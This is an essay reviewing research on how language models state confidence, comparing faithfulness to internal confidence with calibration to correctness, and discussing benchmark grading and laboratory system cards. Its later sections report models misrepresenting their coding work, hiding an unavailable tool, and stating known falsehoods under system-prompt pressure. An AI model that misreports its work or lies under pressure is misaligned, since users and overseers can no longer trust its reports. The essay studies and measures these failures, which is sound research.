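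Yona and colleagues give the example of answers in which a model has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Suppose there are 100 such answers. If the developer tolerates no errors, the model has to decline every question, and users lose 60 right answers. If the model states every answer without hedging, users get 40 confident errors. If it hedges, users keep the 60 right answers, and the 40 errors come with a warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from one she is still testing.

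Users can't tell from the hedge which 40 answers are wrong, and the model makes as many false statements as before. Whether those statements do less harm depends on what users do next. The warning helps someone who can look up a date in a minute, but the user experiments suggest that it does little for someone who has to choose an answer and can't find a better one.

The main appeal of confidence alignment is that it seems achievable. The model only has to match its words to its internal confidence, whereas avoiding errors requires internal signals that separate truths from falsehoods, which they may not do well enough. A model with an internal confidence of 0.6 needs to detect that value and choose words that fit it, whether or not 60% of such answers are right. Yona and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable in principle because the system already contains everything needed to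 solve it.

However, the doctor-like benefit in the 60% example depends on internal confidence being well calibrated, which the feasibility argument does not assume. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, a model that said "probably" each time would report its confidence with perfect faithfulness and still be wrong 70 times. Faithful reporting may be achievable, and it is useful when internal confidence is already accurate, but it doesn't make that confidence accurate.

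### Stability, belief and truth

Measures of internal confidence disagree, so a developer has to choose one. Yona and colleagues measure how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. Anyone can then test the model's statements of confidence, because "I am confident" means that it would probably repeat the answer and "I am uncertain" means that it might well contradict it.

Self-consistency measures how stable a model's answers are, which depends partly on a software setting called temperature. Software that samples from a model usually raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 0.69 and 0.31. Near zero, the model gives the first answer every time, so its self-consistency has risen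 from 60% to 100% although the network is the same. A developer can define self-consistency at one fixed temperature, but needs graded answers to find out which temperature makes it a good guide to accuracy.

A stable answer also isn't necessarily a belief in the ordinary sense. A model may repeat a claim because it was common in the training text or because the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) require it. But readers are likely to take "90% sure" as the chance that the answer is right. A developer could have the model write "I would give this answer nine times out of ten" instead, which would be accurate, but readers would still have to guess how often such answers are right.

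Yona and colleagues also point out that a model's answers may be unstable because it lacks the relevant fact, the question is ambiguous or it is unsure which response its guidelines require, and that each cause calls for different wording. If someone asks who won the World Cup without naming a sport or a year, ten samples might name four teams. A stated confidence of 40% would suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, when it should ask which tournament the user means.

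### When a faithful report misleads

A model's stated confidence can inform the reader even when it differs from the model's internal confidence. If a model gets 60% of its answers right when its internal confidence is 95%, writing "60%" tells the reader how accurate those answers are, whereas faithfully reporting "95%" would mislead them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Direct Confidence Alignment makes a model's reports more transparent and consistent by matching its stated confidence to its internal confidence, which they treat as a reference for the model's uncertainty. The argument has some merit, because most users can't see token probabilities, and a stated confidence that matched them would make them visible in the text. It could also preserve differences between answers, even if the numbers need rescaling.

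But a developer who rescales the numbers before showing them to users gives up their match with the model's internal confidence to make them more accurate. In that case, calibration is the goal and confidence alignment is a step towards it.

Alignment also leaves confident errors as they are. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that they expect only further knowledge to remove. In the imagined model, 20 of the 50 errors have an internal confidence of 95%, and users are least likely to check these. If users behave as before, alignment makes nothing worse, because the model would have stated these errors confidently anyway. But if users learn that the model's hedges are reliable, they may check its unhedged answers less often, and each remaining confident error could do more damage.

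### Who acts on the statement

People respond to the confidence a model expresses, though their decisions don't always improve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that models increasingly pass text to other models. In a chain where one component plans, another retrieves information and a third acts, an overconfident mistake at the start can carry through to the end. Researchers also use models to grade other models' answers, write training data and select examples. If generated training data contains a confident falsehood, the next model can learn it.

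These are good reasons to care about stated confidence, but they support calibration to correctness more directly than a match with internal confidence, because in every case what matters for the next component is whether the text is right. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that leading models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration measures don't detect. A model could do something harmful once in 10,000 runs and still have an excellent ECE.

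Developers may also doubt that users want hedged answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their goal doesn't cover creative writing, and that a model can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain instead of hedging the whole response. That avoids clutter, but developers still have a commercial incentive to make models sound decisive. Models trained on human preferences may sound decisive partly because people prefer decisive answers, so further training on those preferences could undo the benefit of aligning a model's confidence.

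### Closing the gap from the wrong side

The evidence is mixed on how much confidence alignment reduces accuracy. Direct Confidence Alignment hardly changed Gemma's accuracy but lowered Mistral's, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered OLMo2's by a few points. It therefore seems possible to align confidence with little loss of accuracy, but this depends on the model and the method.

A more serious problem is that training can also close the gap by raising internal confidence to the stated level. The answers don't improve, and the developer can no longer use a mismatch between the two figures as a warning sign.

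Zhang and colleagues calculated their targets before training, so their method didn't directly reward higher internal confidence, but Llama's internal confidence rose anyway. Training for correct answers alone can also inflate it, so a developer needs to measure internal confidence after confidence alignment and again after every later stage of training.

Fixed targets can also go out of date, which Yona and colleagues call the "bootstrapping paradox". Models seldom express doubt until developers train them on examples of hedging, but those examples reflect what the model had learned when the developers made them. Training on mismatched examples can teach the model to express doubt about facts it has since learned, or false confidence about facts it hasn't. Developers would need to update the examples as the model changes.

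A definition of faithfulness must also specify which version of the model the stated confidence should match. Yona and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the model's own internal state. When they discuss how later training damages confidence signals, they suggest that the base model often captures the boundary of its knowledge best. A deployed model that stated the base model's confidence might be more useful, but it would no longer be reporting its own. The only reason to prefer the base model's signal is that it predicts correctness better, so even this defence of faithful reporting relies on correctness.

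A model can learn to sound faithful without basing its wording on its internal confidence. For example, it might earn a good faithfulness score by hedging whenever a question names an obscure person, since models tend to be less consistent on obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues consider this a fundamental scientific risk and call for causal tests. The experiments on Gemma, in which changing stored activations changed stated confidence, show one way to run such tests. Repeating them after alignment training would show whether the trained wording still depends on the model's internal signal.

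### Calibrating to correctness

A developer who has answers graded for correctness can avoid most of these difficulties by training the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. Users can then read "80%" as an 80% chance that the answer is correct, whichever internal signals the model used to produce the number.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration to become a standard part of every evaluation. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence is lower on the 10% it gets wrong. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide the grades. They propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat missing calibration results as a gap in a paper's methods.

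But their example needs discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) as well as calibration. A leaderboard should therefore show both, or at least a Brier score. Otherwise, developers could earn a good score with a model that states the same confidence for every answer, as long as that number matches its average accuracy.

Calibration to correctness also depends on graded questions that resemble the ones users ask, and the training experiments show that calibration carries over imperfectly to other questions. Correctness is hard to define for long free-form answers because many responses may be acceptable. Confidence alignment has a similar problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that internal confidence is also hard to define for these answers, since there is no single target text whose probability one could measure.

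### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard benchmarks discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however uncertain the model is.

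Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 72 on average and makes 28 errors, and a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks it higher. If each error subtracted a point, the guessing model would score 44 and the cautious one would still score 60.

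Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair response that contains false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

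Instead, they propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and abstaining scores 0. This reverses the earlier abstention rule by choosing the target first, then setting the penalty so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a target of 67%.) If the target isn't stated, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains may each score better under a different hidden penalty.

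Kalai and colleagues call the ideal response to such instructions "behavioral calibration". The model has to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target, and it doesn't have to state a probability. Evaluators can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets. The ten models that rarely abstained under heavy penalties might do better here, because the instructions state the target.

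The argument is weaker against hedged answers than against abstention. If a grader marks only the answer, "possibly nitrogen" scores the same as "nitrogen", so faithful hedging neither lowers nor raises the benchmark score. A developer who trains for that score therefore has no reason to preserve the hedging.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, but this does not rule out reducing false statements by calibrating stated confidence. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how well a model's probabilities for pieces of text fit the training data, not whether "80% sure" is right 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A later version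 of the model can still say that it doesn't know a birthday, or give a date with very low confidence.

### What laboratories report

Laboratories publish much more about accuracy than about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. The earlier GPT-4 report did show how training on human preferences affected calibration.

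Two cards from September 2026 show what laboratories measure instead of confidence alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes AA-Omniscience, a test in which the model answers factual questions on 41 topics without search. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so wrong answers are penalized as they would be under Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a 50% confidence target.

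Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 doesn't by itself show how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. A model could get that score by answering 57% of questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models have the same factual knowledge, slightly under half of the extra answers were right. The newer model may therefore have become more likely to answer without getting better at recognising its errors.

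OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both measures count errors regardless of how confident the model sounded, so a wrong answer offered as a guess could count the same as one stated as fact.

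A laboratory's definition of honesty can include calibration. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card defined honesty to include expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. An abstention test covers part of this, but it records only whether the model answered, so it can't show whether answers given at 90% confidence were right more often than those given at 60%.

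### Misreporting and deception

A model that states 95% confidence in a wrong answer may do so only because it writes "95%" after almost every answer. To deceive, the model must have information that a claim is false and still make the claim in a way that leads the user to believe it. A gap between stated and internal confidence can occur in both cases, so measuring the gap doesn't distinguish them.

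Ordinary question-answering tests rarely give a model any reason to mislead, so they mainly provide evidence about unintended misreporting. A model can misstate its confidence by a wide margin on trivia without lying, and one that reports it accurately there might still be dishonest if an instruction or a reward favoured a falsehood.

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is designed to distinguish lying from error. Evaluators elicit the model's belief about a claim, then pressure it through the user's message or the system prompt and check whether it contradicts that belief. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception passes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it to do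 so. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but treated the request as low in harm.

Uncertainty doesn't explain that failure, so training the model to report its confidence on trivia might not affect it. Evaluators could test this by asking for a confidence alongside each claim made under pressure and comparing it with the model's internal confidence in that claim. MASK compares what a model writes under pressure with what it writes without pressure, so a model that misstated its belief both times could pass. An internal measure might catch this, so researchers have a reason to test confidence alignment methods outside ordinary question answering.

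OpenAI also tests for false reports about the model's own work. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, evaluators look for claims that the model completed an action or checked a result when it had not. In another test, the search tool is unavailable and evaluators check whether the model says so. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the unavailable tool ten times as often. Evaluators can use the record of the model's actions to tell whether such reports are false, but these rates don't show whether the model had registered that they were false when it wrote them.

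Joglekar and colleagues (2025), cited by Yona and colleagues, trained models to confess their own failures. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. If they had no internal sign of their factual errors, stating uncertainty is a more realistic aim than confessing, though it would also miss errors about which a model is internally confident.

Researchers could check whether the models were uncertain about the errors they did not report by measuring self-consistency on those questions. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, it probably lacked the information needed to flag the error. If its answers varied from sample to sample, that variation was a usable warning signal, and confidence alignment might train the model to report it.
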